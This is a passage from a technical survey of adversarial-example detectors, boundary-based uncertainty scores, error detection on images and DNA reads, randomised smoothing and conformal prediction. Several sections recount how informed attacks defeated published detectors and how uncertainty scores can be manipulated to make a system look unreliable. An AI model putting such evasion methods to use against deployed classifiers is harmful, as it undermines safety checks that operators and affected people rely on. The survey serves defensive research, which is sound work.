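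Tramèr and colleagues also defeated a detector by Hu and colleagues that flags an image if random noise changes the class probabilities too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. The second check reverses the usual hypothesis by treating images too far from the boundary as suspicious. Standard images usually pass both checks, since random noise rarely pushes them across the boundary but an attack does so in a few steps. Hu and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial image stable enough to pass the first check would be too far inside the wrong class to pass the second.

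This turned out to be wrong. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images. The detector counted steps with a non-standard version of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues think it would probably have worked better with the standard version, but they didn't test this.

### What evasion costs

Defenders often reply that a detector is useful even if it only forces the attacker to make larger changes. Cao and Gong argued that images that still fooled their voting method would be more distorted, so other methods could catch them. The next table compares the average L2 change with and without the detector for three defences.

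| Detector | Dataset | Ordinary attack | Informed attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.8 times |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about 5 times |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.9 times |
| Region voting | MNIST | 2.05 | 4.4 | 2.2 times |
| Region voting | CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 1.4 times |
| Region voting | ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.9 times |

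Carlini and Wagner aimed for a particular wrong class, while He and colleagues accepted any wrong class, so the increases in distance are easier to compare than the distances themselves.

The reply is somewhat persuasive for MNIST, where people can see the changes that defeat the vote, although the original digit is still clear. It is much less persuasive for colour pictures. Even changes five times as large were invisible on CIFAR-10, and the attacks on the log-odds test did not need a larger budget.

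Evasion also takes more computation. The slowest attack by He and colleagues took about eight minutes per image on a GeForce GTX 1080. This is an obstacle for an attacker who wants to alter thousands of images, but not for one who needs a single image. The vote also slowed the defender by a larger factor than the attacker, and the defender has to run it on every input.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) makes the same argument for a detector that tracks a user's sequence of queries. OARS, an existing informed attack, evaded the detector only by adding a lot of noise, and the paper argues that any other attack would need similarly large changes. The result of one attack is weak evidence for that claim, because dropout uncertainty also held up fairly well against the first informed attack on it.

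### Attacks on the uncertainty score alone

An attacker may want to change a classifier's confidence rather than its label. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that made ImageNet classifiers less confident in their correct predictions and more confident in their mistakes, without changing any predicted class. In one example, a network labelled a picture of binoculars as a tank. After the attack, it was more confident in this mistake than in its correct label for a real tank.

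The attack worked against ordinary confidence scores, ensembles and dropout, even when the attacker could see only the target network's predicted labels. In the strongest test on EfficientNet, about 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong. The changes to an image can be very small because they don't have to move it across a decision boundary, and someone who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack. But the attacker needs to know the correct labels, which makes large-scale attacks harder.

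An attacker doesn't need the labels to raise or lower uncertainty for every input. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an underconfidence attack that makes all predictions look unreliable, so that people start to ignore the system. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that orders unnecessary tests because a classifier seems unsure about every patient. A low false-alarm rate on untouched images doesn't protect against this attack, because the attacker can make the detector flag correct predictions.

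Ledda and colleagues measure this weakness by the range of uncertainty values that an attacker can reach. For an uncertainty score $U$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, the range runs from

$$U^{\downarrow}(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} U(x+\delta) \qquad\text{to}\qquad U^{\uparrow}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} U(x+\delta)$$

A detector's decision about an image is safe from manipulation only if both ends of the range are on the same side of its threshold. Ledda and colleagues argue from theory and from tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that adversarial training narrows the range, even though it is meant to protect the label. However, networks trained this way are less confident to begin with.

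Their score is the entropy of a single output. zoNNscan is almost the same quantity at small radii, so it should have the same problem. If an attacker finds an image for which a ten-class classifier gives the wrong class a probability of at least 0.99 throughout the cube, zoNNscan can be at most 0.034. The standard MNIST images in Jaouen and Le Merrer's experiment averaged between 0.24 and 0.35, so the altered image would look safer than a typical standard one. Jaouen and Le Merrer tested only FGSM, which is not designed to lower zoNNscan.

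### Standards and recent evaluations

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a detector test it with strong iterative attacks, show that attacks designed with knowledge of the detector fail, use more datasets than MNIST, and release the code. They also asked for detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%, because a detector can have high accuracy and still be useless.

By 2020, tests with informed attackers were common but often too weak. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested against an informed attacker. Stronger attacks circumvented all 13, although some defences still gave partial protection. One classifier built from adversarially trained detectors had a reported accuracy of 55% under attack, which the stronger attack reduced to 37%.

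Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the designers' attacks optimised a poor proxy for success, so they could fail to defeat the defence even if they optimised it perfectly. Other designers reused an attack on an earlier defence without adapting it. Automated testing doesn't solve this problem. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, only partly defeated two defences that hand-designed attacks defeated completely, and it doesn't apply directly to many detectors.

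The final evaluation in *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *Learning to Verify* (2026) says that a credible test should attack each detector directly, check that the attack's changes stay within the budget, and report how often the attack succeeds, so that a weak attack doesn't make the detector look strong. It also notes that detection can be as hard as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed.

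Zhou and colleagues tested USAD, their detector for batches of images, with PGD attacks that also tried to lower its statistics. They attacked each statistic separately, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 and batches made up entirely of adversarial images. The detection rates were:

| Images per batch | Covariance under noise | Variance of features | USAD (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.8% | 18.6% | 81.8% |
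| 20 | 71.4% | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 76.8% | 41.6% | 100% |
| 50 | 91.4% | 61.4% | 100% |

Variance had detected every batch when the attacker ignored the detector, but it was now the weaker of the two statistics. The other, which samples around each image, lost much less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can easily adjust how spread out the features are, but has more trouble making each image stable under noise while keeping its wrong label. This is some of the better evidence that sampling around an input can help against an informed attacker, at least when the defender can combine many inputs.

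The detector's own designers ran this test, using one type of attack on a ResNet-18. They report detection rates but not the share of images that still fooled the classifier, which *Learning to Verify* recommends including. The high rates for USAD could also mean that the attack had difficulty lowering both statistics at once. Similar optimisation problems made other defences look stronger than they were. The log-odds test also kept a detection rate above 70% in its designers' evaluation, but independent researchers reduced that rate to almost nothing within a year.

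An attacker may not even need a better algorithm, since mixing adversarial images with ordinary ones already weakens USAD considerably.

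## Tests on corner cases and misclassified inputs

Boundary uncertainty has a better chance of detecting corner cases, such as odd or ambiguous pictures, than adversarial inputs, because only attackers adapt to a detector. But the classifier already gives a confidence for every picture. A score that takes hundreds or thousands of runs is worth computing only if it finds errors that the confidence misses, and not every study below includes that comparison.

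### Images on which networks disagree

Jaouen and Le Merrer found 182 MNIST images that their three networks labelled differently. They computed zoNNscan, the average normalised entropy in a small cube, for these images and for 1,000 test images, using the same radius of 0.025 as in their FGSM test.

| Network | Mean score, test images | Mean score, disputed images | Mean score, FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
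| MLP | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| CNN | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| IRNN | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The disputed images score higher than the test images on every network, but the two sets of scores overlap more than those of the adversarial and test images did. On the MLP and the CNN, the differences between the means imply that the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at least 31 percentage points at the best threshold. On the IRNN the means differ by only 0.06, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave $p < 0.001$ there too, which at these sample sizes requires a gap of about 16 points between the two rates.

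Jaouen and Le Merrer chose the images in a way that favors the score, because images on which accurate networks disagree tend to lie near the networks' decision boundaries. The group of 182 leaves out any image on which all three networks make the same confident mistake, which is the kind of error a boundary score is most likely to miss.

A network may also have classified many of the disputed images correctly. At least one of the three must be wrong about each image, so on average they misclassified at least a third of the images, but possibly no more than that. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* notes that some corner cases are specific to one network's type or layout, and an image that only the CNN misclassifies isn't a corner case for the MLP.

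Jaouen and Le Merrer see an advantage in finding these images with a single network. But zoNNscan runs that network 10,000 times, while running each of the three networks once finds every disputed image with no false alarms. At this radius, the entropy of one ordinary output would probably have given nearly the same scores.

### Counting competing classes around DNA reads

Karr and colleagues made the fullest count of competing classes, using their DNA classifier. They simulated the 5,869 strings, called reads, so they knew which of the three viruses each came from. The classifier identified the correct virus for 82% of the reads. They then classified all 404 one-letter neighbours of every read.

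| Competing classes among the neighbours | Reads | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,078 | 382 | 9% |
| 1 | 1,601 | 598 | 37% |
| 2 | 190 | 101 | 53% |

The error rate rises steeply with the number of competing classes, but the count is only a moderately good detector of errors. The table implies an AUROC of 0.71. Flagging every read with at least one competing class flags 65% of the errors and 23% of the correct decisions, and most of the flagged reads are correct. Flagging only those with two competing classes lowers the false-alarm rate to 2%, but the detection rate drops to 9%.

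Neighbor Similarity makes finer distinctions because it also accounts for how many neighbours change label. Karr and colleagues compared it with the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen genome and found the two ROC curves "essentially identical". The 404 extra runs per read therefore gave no benefit for this classifier, though they could be useful for one that doesn't output probabilities.

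The classifier's design probably explains the match. It scores a read against each genome by multiplying 100 factors, nearly all of which depend on three consecutive letters. Changing one letter alters at most three of these factors, so a neighbour can get a different label only if the winning genome's lead is small enough for three factors to overturn. That lead also determines the probability. In a neural network, a small change to the input can have a much larger effect, so the two scores may agree less closely.

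Checking every neighbour was feasible because each read has few of them and the classifier is fast. Classifying the 5,869 reads and all their neighbours takes about 2.4 million runs. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 3.1 million values with 256 levels each, so about 800 million pictures differ from it in a single value. We would also learn little from classifying them all, because changing one value in three million hardly ever matters, whereas changing one letter affects 1% of a read and is a plausible mutation or sequencing error. Changing many pixels at once is more informative but makes a full check impossible. Even if each pixel of an MNIST digit could only stay the same or change by one level, there would be about $10^{374}$ combinations.

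The size of the boundary also depends heavily on the classifier. Karr and colleagues tried three others on the same reads:

| Classifier | Correct | Reads with a competing class |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier (above) | 82% | 31% |
| Decision tree | 81% | 76% |
| Random forest | 100% | 37% |
| Neural network | 77% | 37% |

The decision tree is about as accurate as the Bayes classifier, but has more than twice as many reads on its boundary. Even if all the tree's errors were on the boundary, 71% of its correct decisions would be there too. The random forest made no errors on these reads, which were its own training data, so every flag would be a false alarm. Karr and colleagues ask whether a low Neighbor Similarity reflects the read or the classifier, and suggest that the read is more likely to be the problem if it lies on the boundary of several classifiers.

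### Distance to the training data

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input is by comparing the activity inside the network with its activity on training inputs. Let $a(x)$ be the list of outputs from one layer. Take the training input $x_a$ that is nearest to $x$ in this layer and belongs to the class predicted for $x$, and then the training input $x_b$ from any other class that is nearest to $x_a$. The distance-based version is

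$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|a(x)-a(x_a)\|}{\|a(x_a)-a(x_b)\|}$$

Ouyang and colleagues adapted the measure to corner cases, which they expect to find near boundaries. Their first change was to measure the distance to $x_b$ from $x$ instead of from $x_a$. Suppose $x_a$ and $x_b$ are 8 apart. An input halfway between them scores $4/8 = 0.5$ on the original measure and $4/4 = 1$ on the changed one. An unfamiliar input 100 away from both scores 12.5 on the original but only 1 on the changed one. The change makes the measure more sensitive to boundaries, but the measure no longer separates unfamiliar inputs from borderline ones. The best version also replaces each training input with the average of about 20 neighbours, so that one odd training picture can't distort the score.

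| AUROC for misclassified images, range over three layers | Original measure | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94–0.98 | 0.98–0.997 |
| Metal castings, intact or defective | 0.76–0.80 | 0.94–0.99 |

Ouyang and colleagues define corner cases more broadly, but they counted only misclassified images here. The accuracies they give imply about 83 such images on MNIST and 15 among the castings. With only 15 errors, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.07, so the exact figures for the castings mean little. The improvement from about 0.8 to above 0.9 is still large enough to be worth noting.

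The tests didn't compare the measure with the top-class probability, which might have done nearly as well. On both datasets, the best version of the measure reached its highest AUROC, or close to it, at the last layer used. For the castings, this was the output layer, where distances depend on little besides the class scores.

Computing surprise adequacy requires searching the training data, but not sampling around the input. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) say this computation may be prohibitive for a whole test set. They released an equivalent program that cuts the time by up to 97%.

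Chouragui, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation based on Geometric Separation*, compute a related score directly from the inputs. They take the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input of any other class, subtract the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class, and halve the result. If the distances are 7 and 3, the score is 2, and any input within 2 of $x$ is also closer to the predicted class. A negative score means that the nearest training input has a different label from the classifier's prediction. They found that inputs "on the edge" between classes are more likely to be misclassified, and that their score, once calibrated, gave more accurate confidence estimates than calibrating the classifier's own confidence. The edge here is the boundary of a nearest-neighbour rule, which can be far from the classifier's own decision boundary. This may be why the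 score adds information that the classifier's output lacks.

### Ambiguous images

Standard test sets contain too few ambiguous images to test a detector, so Weiss and colleagues generated their own. They used an autoencoder to create images between two classes, such as a shape that could be a 3 or an 8. They did this for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They then tested 16 monitors on four network architectures, training each network five times. The table gives the AUROC for some of the monitors, first on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST. The corrupted images have natural-looking damage, and the invalid ones are clothes given to a digit classifier or digits given to a clothing classifier.

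| Monitor | Ambiguous | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Dropout, label disagreement | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Surprise adequacy (original DSA) | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
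| Autoencoder error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

A single run of the classifier was enough to detect most ambiguous images. Counting how often dropout changed the label worked much less well, probably because most images keep the same label in every run and so get the same score. Counting how often the label changes among samples around the input would have the same weakness wherever no sample crosses a boundary.

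The results also support the concern that mutual information can miss ambiguous inputs. With an ensemble of 20 networks on Fashion-MNIST, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.57, not much better than guessing, while the entropy of the average output had an AUROC of 0.89.

Surprise adequacy was the better choice for corrupted and invalid images, but it did worse than chance on ambiguous ones. Its AUROC of 0.31 means that ambiguous images usually scored as less surprising than ordinary test images. Weiss and colleagues had deliberately included ambiguous images in the training data, so the ambiguous test images resembled ones the network had been trained on.

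This choice probably helped the confidence scores too, because it taught the networks to divide their probability between two classes. For 95% of the ambiguous MNIST images, the two most probable classes were the two that Weiss and colleagues intended. For networks trained only on ordinary digits, the figure was 32%, and on Fashion-MNIST it was 14%. An image that looks to people like both a 3 and an 8 may therefore be far from the boundary between those classes in an ordinary network. The average entropy of the ambiguous digits was still about seven times that of ordinary digits, so such a network would probably detect many of them, but the table doesn't show how many.

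### Comparison with the top-class probability

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made a wider comparison of error detectors in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They argue that separate research communities had been testing their methods on different tasks, and often on the wrong one. In studies of unfamiliar inputs, for example, a detector usually scores higher for flagging anything from outside the training distribution, even if the classifier gets it right. A detector that changes the classifier, such as by adding dropout, also changes which inputs count as errors, so it can get a higher AUROC just by making the classifier commit more errors that are easy to detect.

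They therefore ranked the methods by the error rate among the predictions that remain after the least confident ones are removed, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Suppose a classifier gets one of four inputs wrong. If that input has the lowest confidence, the error rates for keeping one, two, three and four inputs are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, they are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which average 0.52. A lower average is better, and it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the confidence ranking.

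The benchmark covered photographs from wildlife cameras, microscope images of tissue, CIFAR pictures with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths, and images from new classes. Overall, the plain top-class probability did better than the other methods, which included dropout with 50 runs and several networks trained to predict their own errors.

Sampling around the input may still help. On Maganti and Gowda's medical images, changing the input usually worked slightly better than a single run. But a new score has to beat the top-class probability to justify its extra computation, and neither Jaouen and Le Merrer nor Ouyang and colleagues compared their scores with it.

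There is a mathematical reason why closeness to a boundary and low confidence so often coincide. A network's last layer calculates each logit as a weighted sum of features, so the boundaries between classes are flat in the space of features. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, uses this to bound the confidence from both sides. Let $w_k$ be the list of weights for class $k$. The predicted class $i$ leads class $k$ by $\|w_i-w_k\|$ times the distance to the plane where the two tie. If $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are the smallest and largest values of $\|w_j-w_k\|$ over all pairs of classes, then an input at distance $D$ from the nearest boundary has a confidence of

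$$\frac{e^{\rho D}}{e^{\rho D}+C-1} \;\le\; p_{\max} \;\le\; \frac{e^{\rho' D}}{e^{\rho' D}+1}$$

For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, $\rho$ is 0.876 and $\rho'$ is 0.969. At a distance of 5, which is about average for this network, the confidence must lie between 0.90 and 0.99. The distance to the boundary in feature space therefore adds little information to the confidence. This doesn't carry over to distance in pixel space, because the earlier layers can turn a tiny change to an image into a large change in its features. A score computed from samples around the image itself could in principle detect instability that the confidence doesn't show.

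### Confident errors far from every boundary

The lower bound is awkward because it holds everywhere in feature space, including regions with no training data. In Yousefzadeh's example, the features of all the training images fit into a region about 10 across, while the bounds on the whole space are 110 apart. An input 20 from the nearest boundary would get a confidence above 0.999999, regardless of its content.

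A classifier that separates cats from dogs with a straight line labels every point in the plane as one or the other, with no region for "neither", and its confidence grows with distance from the line. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 network that can classify a medical scan as a truck with 100% confidence. The network would probably also classify all samples from a small neighbourhood of the scan as trucks, so the entropy, the label change rate and the number of competing classes would all be close to 0.

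Weiss and colleagues point to feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar picture almost the same features as an ordinary one. The output then looks ordinary too, which may be why confidence was poor at detecting the corrupted and invalid images in their test.

Karr and colleagues measured how often unfamiliar inputs lie on a boundary by running their virus classifier on DNA reads from other sources. Every label it assigned to these reads was wrong, because the true source wasn't among its three classes.

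| Source of the reads | Reads with a competing class | Labelled as adenovirus |
|---|---|---|
| The three training viruses | 31% | 33% |
| *E. coli* | 12% | 93% |
| Random letters | 21% | 91% |
| *P. gingivalis*, a mouth bacterium | 24% | 86% |
| Human chromosome 1 | 45% | 46% |
| Three other viruses | 52% | 47% |

A detector that flags reads with a competing class would catch only 12% of the *E. coli* reads, about half the rate at which it flags correct decisions about the training viruses. It would do better on human DNA and on other viruses, so some unfamiliar inputs do lie near a boundary. Karr and colleagues can't explain why the human reads behave differently from the bacterial ones. They suggest also using the boundary to check a whole dataset. If far fewer reads than usual lie on it, the classifier may be working on data it wasn't built for.

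Karr and Ruane instead kept the test reads fixed and damaged the training data, changing each letter with a given probability. They tested a Bayes classifier, a neural network, a decision tree and a random forest. Accuracy fell steadily until the probability reached 0.75, then collapsed. At 0.75, if the replacements are evenly spread among the other three letters, each letter is equally likely to be any of the four, so the training reads contain no information about their source. Above 0.75, all four classifiers labelled nearly every read as adenovirus, and the share of reads with a competing class began to shrink.

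The four classifiers again agreed, because they were all wrong in the same way. This is a problem for any method that finds corner cases through disagreement, including the one used to select the 182 MNIST images, because networks trained on the same poor data may share their worst mistakes.

Much less damage can make a boundary almost disappear. Karr and Ruane added reads from irrelevant organisms to the training data, starting with about 500, and the boundary around the test reads soon almost disappeared for all three classifiers they tried. The neural network stopped predicting two of the three viruses. It had only one hidden neuron per layer, so larger networks may be less fragile. But anyone who took high Neighbor Similarity as a sign of reliability would have trusted these classifiers more after the change.

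*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) argues that decision boundaries reflect the statistics of the training data, and so can help to recognise unfamiliar inputs without a separate model of that data. The DNA results are compatible with this as long as the detector doesn't rely on unfamiliar inputs always being close to a boundary.

Another remedy is to measure how far an input is from the training data, for which several studies use the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. Yousefzadeh combines this distance with the distance to the boundary. In its simplest form, and apart from an exponent that only rescales it, the measure is

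$$\frac{d_{\text{hull}}+\epsilon}{d_{\text{boundary}}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The score rises if an input is far outside the hull or close to a boundary, so it should cover both kinds of trouble. The balance between them is delicate, however. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, an input inside the hull and only 0.1 from a boundary scores 0.1, and so does an unremarkable one that is 0.5 outside the hull and 5 from a boundary. The full measure adds the distance to the nearest training point and a term for overlapping classes. The abstract says that it detects a considerable portion of mistakes, adversarial inputs and unfamiliar inputs, but the paper's results section contains no results, only a note that they will follow.

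Hwang and Shin (2024) tested a hull-based score, which divides an input's distance from the hull by the average distance between neighbouring training points. A score above 1 means the input lies clearly outside the hull. The score was only weakly related to whether the classifier was right. In the feature space of their CIFAR-10 networks, more than 90% of the test images scored below 1, so distance from the hull could hardly explain the networks' errors. The score was also less useful than surprise adequacy or a confidence score for choosing which CIFAR-100 test images to add to the training data, because those two pick out more of the misclassified images.

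The hull score did better on adversarial images that weren't designed to evade it. A simple classifier using only this score distinguished them from clean images with 88% accuracy on MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72% to 77% for surprise adequacy or confidence. Multiplying the hull score by the confidence-based score raised the accuracy to about 96% on both datasets. Hwang and Shin explain that the confidence-based score detects inputs inside the hull but close to a decision boundary, while the hull score detects inputs outside the hull that get a confident label. They didn't test the combined score on natural errors, where the hull score alone had been weak.

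## What can be proved from sampled neighbourhoods

A detector may survive an attack only because the attack was weak. If the classifier answers by majority vote over samples around an input, those samples can also support a proof that no attack below a certain size will work. Cao and Gong's region-based classifier answers this way, but they had no such guarantee for it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* for votes over samples with added Gaussian noise.

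### Randomised smoothing

Take any classifier $f$ and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ predicts most often for the noisy copies:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The label of $f$ can change abruptly from one point to the next, but the vote shares change slowly, because the noise around two nearby inputs overlaps heavily. Suppose class A has a vote share of $p_A$ at $x$, and an attacker moves the input by $\delta$. The share of A falls the most if the competing class occupies exactly those points that the move makes relatively more likely, which are the ones furthest in the direction of $\delta$. The worst case is therefore a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For A to have a share of $p_A$ at $x$, this boundary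 must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away. After the move, the input is closer to it by $\|\delta\|_2$, and the share of A is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

By the same argument, a runner-up with a share of $p_B$ can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The two shares meet at a distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

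so $g$ returns A for every input closer to $x$ than $R$. With only two classes, $p_B = 1-p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The distance estimate of Ford and colleagues uses the same formula, but it needs a nearly flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius holds for any shape. Cohen and colleagues also prove that it can't be improved without knowing more about $f$ than the vote shares.

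The exact shares are out of reach for a neural network, so the practical procedure estimates them:

1. Run $f$ on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run $f$ on $n$ new copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first copies would bias the count, since they were the ones that selected the candidate.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the candidate's true share that is wrong with a probability of at most $\alpha$.
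4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

If all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For 10,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound is 0.99931, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99931)$ is 3.20. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the certified radius is about 0.80. The next table shows how quickly the radius shrinks when some copies disagree.

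| Votes for the top class, of 10,000 | Lower bound on its share | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 9,900 | 0.987 | 0.55 |
| 9,000 | 0.890 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | 0.585 | 0.05 |
| 5,100 | 0.494 | abstains |

Taking more samples increases the radius only slightly. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the radius is 0.95, and reaching a radius of 1 takes about 220,000. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of 1.74, and covering that would take trillions of copies at this noise level.

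Stronger noise extends the radius more cheaply, but makes the pictures harder to classify. Even at $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical length of 14, about 17 times the certified radius of 0.80. A network that has seen only clean pictures can't be expected to cope with this, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. For each radius on ImageNet, they chose the noise level that certified the most correct predictions:

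| L2 radius | Noise level $\sigma$ | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

With 100,000 copies, certifying one picture took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Taking a vote without computing a radius was much faster, at 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

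Samples from a cube, such as zoNNscan's, can also support a guarantee, but a very small one. If an attacker moves the centre of a cube of radius $r$, the old and new cubes still share at least $1-\|\delta\|_1/(2r)$ of their volume, where $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, so no label's vote share can change by more than $\|\delta\|_1/(2r)$. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) takes this bound from Levine and Feizi. Even if every point in the cube has the same label, the majority is guaranteed only while $\|\delta\|_1$ is below $r$. At the zoNNscan radius of 0.025, that covers a change of about six brightness levels to a single pixel, whereas an FGSM attack that changes every MNIST pixel by 0.2 can reach a total of 157. This calculation ignores the clipping of pixel values, which would complicate it.

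### What a certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, not to $f$. Suppose an engineer samples around a picture, obtains a radius of 0.80, and then uses the ordinary prediction $f(x)$. An attacker may still change that prediction with a perturbation of length 0.1, because a nearby pocket of another class can be too small to change the result of the vote. To benefit from the proof, the engineer has to use the vote as the prediction and accept its lower accuracy and extra computation.

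A certified prediction can also be wrong, since the proof shows only that nearby inputs get the same label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$, smoothing certified 70.1% of the pictures at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.1% of all pictures were both certified and correctly labelled. So one in five certified predictions was wrong, and no change within that radius would correct it. Boundary scores also miss these confident errors.

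Certificates can be used to detect attacks of length $r$ or less that change the vote, with a proven detection rate. The detector flags every incoming picture that doesn't get a certificate of radius $r$. If such an attack has occurred, the original picture lies within $r$ of the received one and has a different label, so a certificate for the received picture would be false, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. On the same ResNet-50, this detector would also falsely flag 30% of standard pictures at $r = 0.14$ and 45% at $r = 0.5$. An attacker can cause alarms on purpose, too. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly shorter than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, which makes the procedure abstain at a high rate.

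Zargarbashi and colleagues found that a test on one noisy copy of the input can replace most of the sampling if the defender accepts a weaker guarantee. The test approves a prediction if the classifier's confidence on that copy is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled pictures and choose a value at which the test rarely approves pictures that the certificate doesn't. On average, an attack can then change the label and still get approval for at most 5% of future inputs. At a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56% of pictures, compared with 70% for the full certificate, and reduced the number of classifier runs per picture from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 are for the vote that chooses the label.

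At a radius of 0.5, the lower-compute test approved only 29%, compared with 55%. The 5% limit is also an average over all kinds of input, so the rate can exceed 5% for a rare class. The limit therefore gives little assurance if attacks are concentrated on that class.

### Sets of classes that contain the true one

Instead of abstaining when several classes are plausible, a classifier can return all of them. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing such sets so that they contain the true class with a stated probability. For 90% coverage, it works as follows:

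1. Set aside $n$ labelled pictures that the classifier hasn't trained on.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the classifier does on it, such as 1 minus the probability of the true class.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new picture, compute the score of every possible class and return all classes that score no more than the threshold.

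With 99 pictures, the threshold is the 90th score. If that is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A picture with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets a set of three, and one with 0.97 for a single class gets a set of one. The method works because the score of the new picture's true class is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. This requires the new picture and the calibration pictures to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, though a poor one produces large sets.

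An attack breaks exchangeability. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, attacked test pictures with PGD, and the coverage of ordinary conformal sets fell from 90% to 27% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet. Their remedy is to smooth the scores in the same way as the votes. For a score $S$ between 0 and 1, they use

$$\tilde S(x,y) = \Phi^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[S(x+\varepsilon,\,y)\big]\Big)$$

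A change of L2 length $d$ can raise this smoothed score by at most $d/\sigma$, so Gendler and colleagues raise the threshold by the same amount. The true class is then still in the set after the attack if it would have been in the set for the clean picture. They usually set $\sigma = 2d$, which raises the threshold by 0.5. In the example above, an average score of 0.85 corresponds to a smoothed score of 1.04. The new threshold of 1.54 corresponds to an average score of 0.94, so a class now needs an average probability of only 0.06 to enter the set. The proof assumes that the defender knows the maximum length of the attack and that the clean picture is exchangeable with the calibration set.

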